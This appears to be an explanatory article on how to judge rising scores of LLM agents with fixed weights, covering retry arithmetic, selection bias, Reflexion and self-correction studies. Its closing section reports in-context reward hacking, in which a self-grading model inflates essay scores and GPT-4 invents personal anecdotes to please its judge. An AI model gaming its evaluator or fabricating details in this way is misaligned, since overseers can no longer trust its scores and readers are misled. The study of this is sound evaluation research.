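# Measuring whether LLM agents with fixed weights learn from feedback: the validity of rising scores

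## How agents with fixed weights improve, and what a rising score can mean

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits a result. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining a model is expensive, and developers who rent one from another company often cannot retrain it at all. They can still change the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model receives tasks and acts.

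Since about 2023, researchers have built many agents that revise parts of their own harness in response to feedback, and have described them as learning or self-improving. The model's weights stay fixed, and anything that carries over from one attempt to the next is stored outside the model in an artifact, such as a prompt, a file of notes, a reusable written procedure (a "skill") or a piece of code. In the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe changes around the model as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to its weights.

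The usual evidence that such an agent learns is a score that rises over the rounds. Greater skill can raise the score, but so can extra attempts, luck, easier tasks or a lenient grader.

### The feedback loop

Suppose an agent that answers questions about a company's sales spreadsheets is asked for total sales in March. It adds up the column, including a last row that already holds the total, and returns double the right figure. The answer is marked wrong because it doesn't match the answer key, which serves as the evaluator here. The model then reads a record of its attempt and the verdict, and adds a line to a notes file saying to check whether the last row is a total before summing a column. The next attempt starts with an empty conversation, but the harness copies the notes file into the prompt, and the agent leaves the row out. If someone deletes the file, the old mistake can come back,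 because the model itself hasn't changed.

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, write the same loop as a formula. An agent at checkpoint t is a fixed model M plus an inventory of artifacts I(t). The next inventory is I(t+1) = U(I(t), E(t)), where E(t) is the evidence from the latest round of training tasks and U is the model itself, working as an editor. In their chess experiments, the model played 16 training games per round, read the games and the feedback on its moves, and proposed a revision to the inventory. The revision took effect only if it passed structural and execution checks. These checks establish that a new tool runs but not that it helps, so an accepted revision can make the agent worse.

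Feedback can carry very little information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights, and one form of feedback in the study is a single bit after each task, indicating whether the final state of a database matches the correct one. A customer who confirms that a problem is solved gives about as much information.

Developers run this loop in several ways, and a higher score means something different in each. The agent may retry the same task with a note about its last failure, as in Reflexion, the first well-known example. That note may contain only "the answer is not 84,000", which helps with just the March question. Or the agent may carry its notes to new tasks, so that it still has the line about total rows when it works on a different spreadsheet. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, between adaptation during a task and adaptation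 between tasks.

A developer can also search over many versions of an artifact, such as the notes file. A proposer, usually a language model, writes several candidates, and the agent attempts a set of tasks with each. A selector then uses the scores to choose which version to keep. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this proposer-selector loop as the common form of what it calls agent evolution. The most common selection rule is greedy selection, which replaces the current version with the highest-scoring candidate only if that candidate scored higher than the current version.

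These arrangements are easy to confuse in a results table, because a search over five harnesses on 50 tasks also makes five attempts at every task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore define parallel attempts, step-by-step refinement of one answer, and evolution of a shared harness in the same notation and give each the same budget. Without equal budgets, a reader cannot tell how much of a higher score comes from the new harness rather than the four extra attempts.

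### Three claims that one curve may have to support

The most modest claim is that one particular output improved. For example, the agent's first answer about March was wrong and its second is right. Comparing both answers with the answer key is enough to verify this, but it doesn't show whether the agent would do any better on April.

A stronger claim is that the artifact helps on new tasks. Evidence for this has to come from held-out tasks, which played no part in writing or selecting the artifact. If the agent scores higher on the questions that shaped its notes, the notes may contain a general method or just the answers. The comparison also needs the same model without the artifact, on the same held-out tasks, with the same number of attempts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, add that the grader should not share the errors of the judge that guided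 the search. New tasks do little to expose a grading flaw if the same flawed judge scores them.

The most ambitious claim is that the system is getting better at improving. But an agent's scores can rise every round even if the improver, the procedure that edits the agent, stays the same, because each round's edits build on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues propose a swap test to check whether the improver itself has got better. An earlier and a later version of the improver start from the same agent with the same budget, and an independent evaluation compares the agents they produce. The shared starting point matters because a later improver normally inherits a better agent, so the agents it produces score higher even if its edits are no better. Chen and colleagues read 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found that only four compared improvers from the same starting point with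 the same budget.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) quantify the same property. They separate the task agent, which does the work, from the meta agent, which rewrites agents. To compute their measure, improvement@k, they hold the meta agent fixed, let it produce up to k new task agents, and pick one by its score on validation tasks. Improvement@k is the selected agent's gain on separate test tasks. On grading solutions to olympiad mathematics, their initial meta agent had a median improvement@50 of zero. A task score alone would have shown that the task agent graded poorly, but not that the meta agent was also poor at producing better graders.

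Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving agents are separate claims that need separate tests. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another that does machine-learning and programming tasks. The models in both roles stayed fixed. Over eight days the loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade of the best agent so far rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Those grades come from the same tasks the loop used to select rewrites, so the researchers also ran the starting agent and two of the improved ones on four outside benchmarks. Both improved agents beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the new code helps on new tasks. The researchers then had one of the improved agents do the rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered agent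 that had done the job before, in three runs each from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The researchers call this result inconclusive, so it remains open whether the improved agent is also better at improving agents.

### What the vertical axis can hold

Papers and product pages plot at least four different quantities as progress, and two of them cannot go down.

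| Quantity | Can it fall? | Shape if the agent learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score in each round | Yes | Flat, with scatter |
| Best score so far | No | Rises quickly, then flattens |
| Tasks solved within k attempts (pass@k) | No, as k grows | Rises quickly, then flattens |
| The evaluator's rating | Yes | Depends on the evaluator; may rise while correctness does not |

The mean score per round is the share of tasks the agent solves with the artifact it has at that moment, so it can fall as well as rise. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at the board game Go, but its score dropped sharply at the last checkpoint because it had made an error in building a tool. A best-so-far curve would have stayed at its peak and hidden this drop. Such a curve is reasonable for a developer deciding which version to ship, but it is a poor record of how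 each revision affected the score.

Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the standard way to estimate it. Suppose an agent solved a task in c of m recorded attempts. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from those m all failed is C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting this chance from one and averaging the result over tasks gives pass@k. With k = 1, it equals the ordinary mean score. Its pessimistic counterpart, pass^k, is the share of tasks the agent solves in all k attempts, which can only fall or stay level as k grows.

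A chart of tasks solved after one, two and three rounds of retrying is a pass@k curve, even if it isn't labeled as one. A task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, even if the agent would fail a later attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a real harness gain in pass@1, because a better harness should raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the benefit appears only when someone can pick among several attempts, the extra attempts are a more likely cause than the harness.

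An evaluator's rating can rise or fall, and what it measures depends on who or what gives it. Unit tests and answer keys tie the score to an outcome, at least for tasks that have one. For essays, plans and research reports, developers often use another language model as a judge, and the curve then shows how that model rated the work.

### The same curves with no learning at all

How much of a rise needs explaining? One way to answer is to work out the curves for an agent that never changes.

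If an agent attempts 50 tasks per round, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the standard deviation of one round's score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50, or about 7 percentage points. Roughly two rounds in three will score between 43% and 57%. The difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so chance alone could easily produce a rise from 45% in the first round to 55% in the last.

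A plot of the best score so far tends to rise even when the agent doesn't change. The expected maximum of several noisy scores is above their mean, and the gap grows with the number of scores. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the gap as about 1.03 standard deviations for four scores and 1.77 for sixteen; for ten it is about 1.54. The unchanging agent's best-so-far curve therefore starts near 50%, passes 57% by the fourth round and is near 61% by the tenth. It climbs steeply and then levels off, much as people expect a learning curve to do. Leaving ties aside, it ends higher than it began nine times in ten, because the first round has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best. If the "best" version is scored again on 50 tasks, its expected score is 50%.

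Ten different notes files, all equally good, would produce the same curve as one file used for all ten rounds, and keeping the top scorer would show an 11-point improvement that does not exist. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the rule of keeping whatever scored higher to a researcher testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing whichever come out significant. Hu and Tang saw a nearly pure case of this false improvement in one of their settings, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on held-out tasks ended 0.6 points below the start. For comparisons of this kind, Zeng and colleagues plot the real curve beside an "equal-quality null", computed as if every candidate had the same success rate, and count only the gap between the two as a sign of real differences.

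The effect shrinks with more tasks: at 500 per round, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the best of ten rounds to about 53%. Reusing the same tasks also reduces the scatter somewhat, because the agent will solve some of them nearly always and others almost never, and those add little randomness. The coin-toss figure is therefore an upper estimate when tasks repeat. It is still the right order of magnitude, since identical runs on 500 software tasks in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points from lowest to highest.

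Retries produce a larger rise in score without any learning. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts is 1 − 0.7^k. This share is 30%, 51%, 66%, 76% and 83% for one to five attempts, even though the agent uses no feedback or memory.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, so retries raise the score much less than the equal-chance formula predicts. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent repeatedly on the same problems, with nothing carried over between attempts. It solved 34.4% of the problems on one attempt and 52.9% within five, while the formula predicts 88%. It solved 15.5% of the problems on all five attempts, compared with a prediction of about 0.5%. Some problems were easy for this agent, but many were nearly hopeless, and retrying those gained little. For a given average success rate, retries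 help most when all problems are equally difficult. A skeptic who used the formula as a baseline could therefore dismiss real learning. A better baseline is the score the same agent gets with the same number of attempts and no feedback.

The same idea works for any plotted quantity. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) study models that do change their weights. They ask researchers to run a no-op control for every statistic, by running the whole procedure with the update switched off, and to report the result with an interval. For a fixed-weight agent, that means running the rounds with the original artifact left in place.

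### Unlabelled metrics

A company's website might show a chart titled "Our agent learns from feedback", with "Round" on the horizontal axis and "Performance" on the vertical axis. Its five points are at 30, 51, 66, 76 and 83.

If the numbers are percentages of 50 new tasks solved in one attempt each, scored against an answer key, the rise is far too large to be chance and the agent has probably learned a great deal. If they are cumulative percentages of one set of tasks solved by each round, they match the retry arithmetic exactly and require no learning. The chart looks the same in both cases. A metric can be unlabelled in the sense that its chart omits the unit, task set, evaluator or number of runs.

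A rising score can mislead in different ways, depending on which label is missing. If the task set is not given, the score may have risen because the notes file filled up with answers to recurring questions, or because the easier questions came last. If the evaluator is not given, a lenient judge may have replaced a strict answer key after the first round. A line from a single run may show the luckiest of several runs, or a rise that would not recur in a second run.

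Research papers also leave gaps here, though less glaring ones. Zeng and colleagues examined 171 results in the main tables of nine papers on agent evolution. None of the results had a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one complete run of the improvement loop. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that 60% reported a score on tasks not used in selection, while 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the full loop.

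A metric can also be unlabelled in the machine-learning sense, meaning that nobody supplied the correct answers. Suppose the company improves its caption so that the chart is fully labelled. The points are now mean ratings out of 100, on 50 new tasks per round, averaged over ten runs, and the rater is the same model that writes the answers. A reader can conclude that the model rates its later answers more highly, but not that those answers are more often correct, because the ratings weren't based on correct answers. In the spreadsheet example, the notes file might have gained a line telling the agent to describe its checks in detail and state the total with confidence. That could raise the rating of a doubled total as easily as that of a correct one.

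Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers did not change. Ren and colleagues warn of the same danger whenever one judge is used both to guide the updates and to measure progress, because the system can adapt to the judge's biases. They recommend using a different judge for the final report and checking its scores against tasks with verifiable answers or against human review. The check matters more than the change of judge, because two language models can both score the same wrong answer highly for the same reasons. A person who works through 50 of the spreadsheet answers from the first round and 50 from the last will find out how many of those totals are right.

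## Reflexion: counting the tasks solved after repeated attempts

Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the agent mentioned above that retries a task with a note about its last failure. Researchers still use it as a baseline. It has three components. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the record and writes a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do next time. The harness then resets the task, adds those sentences to the actor's prompt and starts a new attempt. It keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the prompt stays within the model's length limit.

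In one published example, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. It picks up the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. The reflection records that the lamp is on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first, and the second attempt succeeds. The note contains information from experience, but only about the location of one lamp in one room.

Shinn and colleagues reported gains over baseline agents on three main benchmarks, though the three gains don't measure the same thing. The gain was 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of retrying on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores; 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and up to 11 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

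### What each gain counts

The ALFWorld curve shows the cumulative share of 134 tasks solved. The agent does not retry a solved task, so this is a pass@k curve and cannot fall. By the end, the agent had solved 130 tasks. The baseline agent also retried the tasks it failed, but without reflections, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. Since both agents could benefit from retrying, the gap between them is some evidence that the reflections helped.

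The HotPotQA results depend more on the answer key. After each attempt, the harness compared the agent's answer with the key, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, until it had failed three times in a row. The agent could therefore infer from every retry that its last answer was wrong, and it never risked spoiling a correct answer by revising it. Shinn and colleagues write that the agent corrects its mistakes without access to the correct answer, which is true in the sense that the agent never reads it. The gain also varied with the model. The version of the agent that searches Wikipedia gained 12 points with GPT-4 and 25 with the older text-davinci-003.

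The HotPotQA experiments had two controls. In one, agents retried without reflections and solved none of the questions they had failed the first time, which is surprising for a model whose output varies between attempts. In the other, the agent saw the record of its previous attempt but no written reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points, or eight questions out of 100.

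On HumanEval, by contrast, the model writes up to six unit tests of its own, revises its program until it passes them or the attempts run out, and submits one final version for grading by the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent doesn't see the hidden tests' results while retrying, so the score is a fair pass@1 for the whole agent. The score rose from 80% for GPT-4 alone to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method lowered the score from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to the self-written tests. Programs that passed them were wrong about 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

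To find out which component mattered in programming, Shinn and colleagues removed tests and reflection one at a time on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. The pattern suggests that reflection helps only when the model has a reliable signal that it has failed. However, the 8-point gain amounts to four problems, and one standard deviation of a score at this level is about 7 points, so the result is weak evidence about which component produced the gain.

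### The correct answer as a stopping rule

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much of the gain on reasoning questions depends on the answer key. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the harness checked each answer against the key and stopped once the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide without a key whether to keep its answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and the same 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues used.

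| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row when the answer key was used to decide whether to revise an answer, but fell in every row when the model's own judgment was used instead. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per benchmark, but GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA, over 1,221 questions, is too large for that. The review prompt asked for problems with the model's answer, which implied that there were some and might have caused the drops. Huang and colleagues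 therefore tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy still fell.

Suppose a share a of the first answers is right. A revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability r, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability w. If the model may revise every answer, accuracy after one round is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r. If the harness uses the answer key to keep every right answer, accuracy is a + (1 − a)r. This can never be less than a, however poor the revisions are, because they can add right answers but not remove them.

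Even random guessing raises the score under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. A program that made two different random guesses among those four would correct half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached by reviewing its work.

Newer data show the same effect in a model that is neither guessing nor collapsing. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Revision changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. If an answer key had prevented revision of the right answers, measured accuracy would have risen to 47.75%.

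Huang and colleagues found two further ways in which revision can look better than it is. The first is that it lets the model produce more answers. On GSM8K, several copies of a model that criticized one another's solutions reached 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, without any criticism, gave 88.2%. Extra attempts can therefore raise accuracy even when nobody knows the right answer.

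A score can also rise because the first prompt was poor. In an earlier study, a model had to write sentences that used all of 20 to 30 given words, and its score rose when feedback pointed out the missing ones. The original instruction had never clearly said that all the words were required, so the feedback was supplying part of the task description. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first answer covered 81.8% of the words, and revising it lowered the figure to 75.1%.

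### Retrying without the reflections

The HumanEval result escapes the objection about answer keys, since the model wrote its own tests. It still involves more than one attempt, and the 80% for GPT-4 alone does not. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, supplied the missing comparison. They ran Reflexion and several other agents five times each on all 164 HumanEval problems, and added three baselines with no reflection or memory:

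- Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests included in the problem description.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's output varies.
- Escalation begins with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, with GPT-4 last.

| Agent | Mean accuracy (range over five runs) | Mean cost per run |
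|---|---|---|
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |

The retry baseline's worst run beat Reflexion's best run, at about two-thirds of the cost. Reflexion's mean was slightly below that of GPT-4 alone, although their ranges overlap. Kapoor and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4 that was already much better at these problems than the version available to Shinn and colleagues, so any method had less room to improve the results. Kapoor and colleagues also repeated the tests with the June 2023 versions of the models and found largely the same pattern.

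These results do not show that reflections are useless, because the agents differed in more than reflection. Reflexion ran with its published settings, which allow at most two iterations, while retry had up to five attempts. Reflexion's model also wrote its own tests, which can be wrong. In the original HumanEval experiment, 40% of the programs that failed the self-written tests were correct, so the agent had reason to change programs that already worked. The table does show that a score near 90% on HumanEval is not evidence of learning from reflection. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps, and suggest that it may matter more on harder programming tasks.

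Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *VRL-Bench*, again using ALFWorld and HotPotQA, with GPT-4o mini as the actor. Every condition shared the same first attempt and had the same limit on further ones, so only the use of reflections differed. On ALFWorld, the agent solved about 57% of the 134 tasks on the first attempt. Within six attempts, it reached 74.6% without reflections and 76.1% with them. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from retrying. The gap between the two conditions was two tasks, or 1.5 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 2023 experiment.

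On HotPotQA, retrying without reflections took the agent from 36% to 50% in five attempts, while the agent with reflections finished at 49%. Plain retries solved fourteen questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas Shinn and colleagues had seen them solve none. The model was different, so this doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a retry baseline will never improve.

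The agent solved nearly the same number of ALFWorld tasks with and without reflections, but the reflections affected which tasks it solved. With them it solved 15 tasks that it missed without them, and missed 13 that it otherwise solved. A reflection can direct the next attempt to the right desk, or commit it to a mistaken explanation of the failure. When the harness withheld reflections from a random quarter of the retries, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks, more than when it always or never received them. Bai and colleagues also compared Reflexion with plain retries across three more recent small models and two sets of web tasks. Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons. Its effect ranged from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 4, both on the shopping benchmark WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues had given up after four rounds without progress.

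Small models can do worse with feedback than without it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave coding models up to eight retries on 378 Python problems. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% at the first attempt. It reached 68.8% when each retry included the failed program and its test results, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But it reached 74.9% when each retry started fresh, without that information. Models often wrote almost the same program again when the failed one was in the prompt. The gap was smaller for more capable models, and for the 7-billion-parameter model there was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of retry.

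### When a success signal is available in use

The best defence of Reflexion is that some tasks come with a usable success signal. A programmer may already have a test suite, and a simulator reports whether a chore is done. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) lists checks that need no answer key, such as whether an API call returned a valid response or whether generated code runs. Huang and colleagues accept this point. Their objection concerns questions such as school mathematics problems, where anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

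Retrying until a check passes is a sensible way to build a product if the check is trustworthy and a failed attempt does no harm. The cumulative count then measures how many tasks the system completes within its limit, which customers care about. A gain in that count is real even if extra attempts produced it.

The check has to match what the user wants, because code can run without errors and still double a sales total. In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, escalation scored below GPT-4 alone because the harness sometimes accepted programs from the cheaper models that passed the example tests but failed the full ones, so it never called GPT-4 for those tasks. Retrying also requires a way to start over, which is possible in ALFWorld but not after an agent has emailed the wrong customer.

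The count does not measure learning across tasks, because the agent uses Reflexion's notes only in later attempts at the same task. It is more plausible that the agent learns within a task, provided that it solves more tasks with reflections than with plain retries on the same budget. The 2023 ALFWorld result met that standard, but the later replication found almost no net advantage.

Recent writing sometimes conflates these claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the 91% on HumanEval to show that written self-critique can substitute for weight updates. It compares that score with a 67% baseline, although Shinn and colleagues measured 80% for GPT-4. The reflections also applied to one programming problem at a time, whereas a weight update affects every later task. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) still uses the cumulative count, giving its Reflexion baseline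 two trials and recording a success if either one succeeds. This is a reasonable way to score a two-trial agent, provided readers don't compare the result with a single-attempt score.

### Better feedback and newer models

Reflexion used 2023 models, and its feedback often consisted only of "wrong". Better feedback might have made the reflections more useful. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. When a solver model answered a question incorrectly, a second model explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where there was one, the full solution. The harness masked the final answer in the explanation, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. As in Reflexion, a question that had been solved still counted as solved in later rounds, so the scores could not fall.

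Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below this target on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

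Poor explanations do not account for most of the shortfall. Another model classified the questions that the two Claude versions still got wrong after ten rounds on four of the benchmarks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. On multiple-choice questions, the models could eventually have found the right answer by ruling out each rejected option, but they often repeated the same one or two wrong choices. Making the solver generate 25 answers and discard those already rejected reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

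The same experiments also provide good evidence that the content of feedback matters. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong. The number of rounds and the stopping rule were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. Some of the gain may come from hints in the explanations, which could include intermediate steps of the solution. Using those hints is still using feedback, but it requires a helper that already has the answer.

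Models without such a helper have also improved since Huang and colleagues' tests. Stav and colleagues had five newer models revise their answers without labels or outside feedback, and accuracy rose in most comparisons. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. On SAT problems, revision turned at most 2.1% of answers from correct to incorrect. These are real improvements in the final answers, because the study did not use an answer key to exempt correct answers from revision. But the baseline was a single answer, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from reviewing the first answer and how much from solving the problem a second time.

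Other experiments help explain why self-review is unreliable elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not apply it. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised pass rates for every model tested on an open-ended task, yet about 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original kind of failure.

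The most recent comparison of reflecting with starting over favors reflection more than earlier ones did. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to program solvers for large planning problems, using a prescribed algorithm. After a failure, the model either started afresh or diagnosed the failed program and revised it, with up to ten attempts in all. Retries succeeded 66% of the time with reflection and 39% with a fresh start. Those percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a problem that keeps failing adds a retry to the total each time. By the safer measure of problems solved within three attempts, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 100% with reflection and 92.6% with fresh attempts, while GPT-6 Luna did about equally well either way.

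The advantage depended on what the feedback contained. When a judge model rejected a program for misusing the algorithm, the feedback described the defect, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a solution was merely too far from the best possible value, the feedback indicated only that the agent had to improve. Most of the remaining failures with reflection were of this second kind.

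## Essays revised and graded by the same model

Essays have no answer key, so the same model sometimes both writes and grades the drafts. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what a rising grade means in that case. The models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now outdated, but the design is still useful because human graders scored the same essays with the same rubric.

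### One essay, three scores

Pan and colleagues began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model acted as judge, commenting on each essay and scoring it from 1 to 10 on style, depth, details and conventions (grammar and punctuation), with a separate overall score. Another copy acted as author and revised the essay using the comments and scores. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. Each revision replaced the previous version even if it scored lower, so the average score could not rise just because the researchers kept versions that happened to score well.

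The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds of dialogue. The four combinations gave 92 sequences of essays per model.

Each essay received three kinds of score. The judge inside the loop graded it with access to earlier drafts, comments and scores. An "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric, graded each essay without that history, and its scores did not affect later revisions. Three people from a pool of 23 freelancers with a background in the humanities also graded each essay. None of them saw two versions from the same sequence, so they could not reward an essay for being better than its previous draft.

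The gap between the in-loop score and the offline judge's score isolates the effect of the history, since the model, the rubric and the essay are the same. The gap between the offline judge's score and the human score measures how far the model's preferences differ from the humans'. A developer running such a loop would normally see only the in-loop score, and the total error in that score is its distance from the human score.

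With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop score then climbed well above the human score and leveled off, while the human score fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade much as people did when it graded a single essay, but not when it graded the essay as the latest in a series.

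The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw more history than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4's in-loop scores were also too high, but by less. Human scores lagged behind them in the middle rounds and then rose, so the two sets of scores did not move in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

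In a sample run with GPT-3.5, an essay's score for details rose from 5 to 8 after a revision that mostly reworded it. The judge's feedback on the original was that it lacked vivid sensory description. In the revision, for example, a wind that "was howling so loudly" became one that "howled loudly", and the judge then praised the essay's vivid sensory descriptions.

Another weakness is that the judge can give high scores to an essay with invented details, as it did in a GPT-4 run. The original essay was general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. GPT-4 invented a lonely semester at college and a best friend named Lisa, a lawyer. By the third revision the judge was giving 10 for everything. An applicant could not honestly submit that essay, but the rubric did not cover truthfulness. Human graders would not have caught the problem either, because they had only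 the text and could not check whether the anecdotes were true.

### Better grammar in a better-scoring essay

As GPT-3.5 revised the essays, conventions was the only rubric item on which the human and in-loop scores both kept rising. On style, depth and details, human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few rounds, although the in-loop judge continued to rate the essays highly.

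An overall score can hide opposite changes in the items it covers. Suppose grammar rises from 6 to 9 while style, depth and details each fall from 7 to 6. The average stays at 6.75, so the essay appears unchanged. A grader who gives grammar more weight than the other items would report an improvement. Pan and colleagues asked for the overall score separately instead of computing an average, so the model and the humans may have weighted the items differently from each other.

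Newer models show a similar split in translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their own translations of literary texts and hired professional translators to mark the errors. The table shows how the translators' scores changed after the models were simply asked to improve their translations. The overall score is calculated separately, not by averaging the other columns.

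| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Human judges rated all four models' translations as better overall, but three of the four lost a little accuracy, which some readers value more than style.

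### In-context reward hacking and its possible causes

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing more of what the reward was meant to measure. It usually happens during training, as the model's weights change. Pan and colleagues call their result in-context reward hacking because the weights stay fixed and the model's behavior changes in response to text in its prompt. They define it as a divergence between the evaluator's scores and human scores on the same criteria. A separate 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and others uses the term more broadly. In that paper, a model revised tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic.

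Jane Pan and colleagues propose a two-part mechanism. The same model revises and grades the essays, so an edit that it wrongly classifies as an improvement when revising will also count as one when grading. The shared history makes this worse because, as the dialogue grows, the instructions that separate the two roles make up less of each prompt, and both copies come to misinterpret the rubric in the same way.

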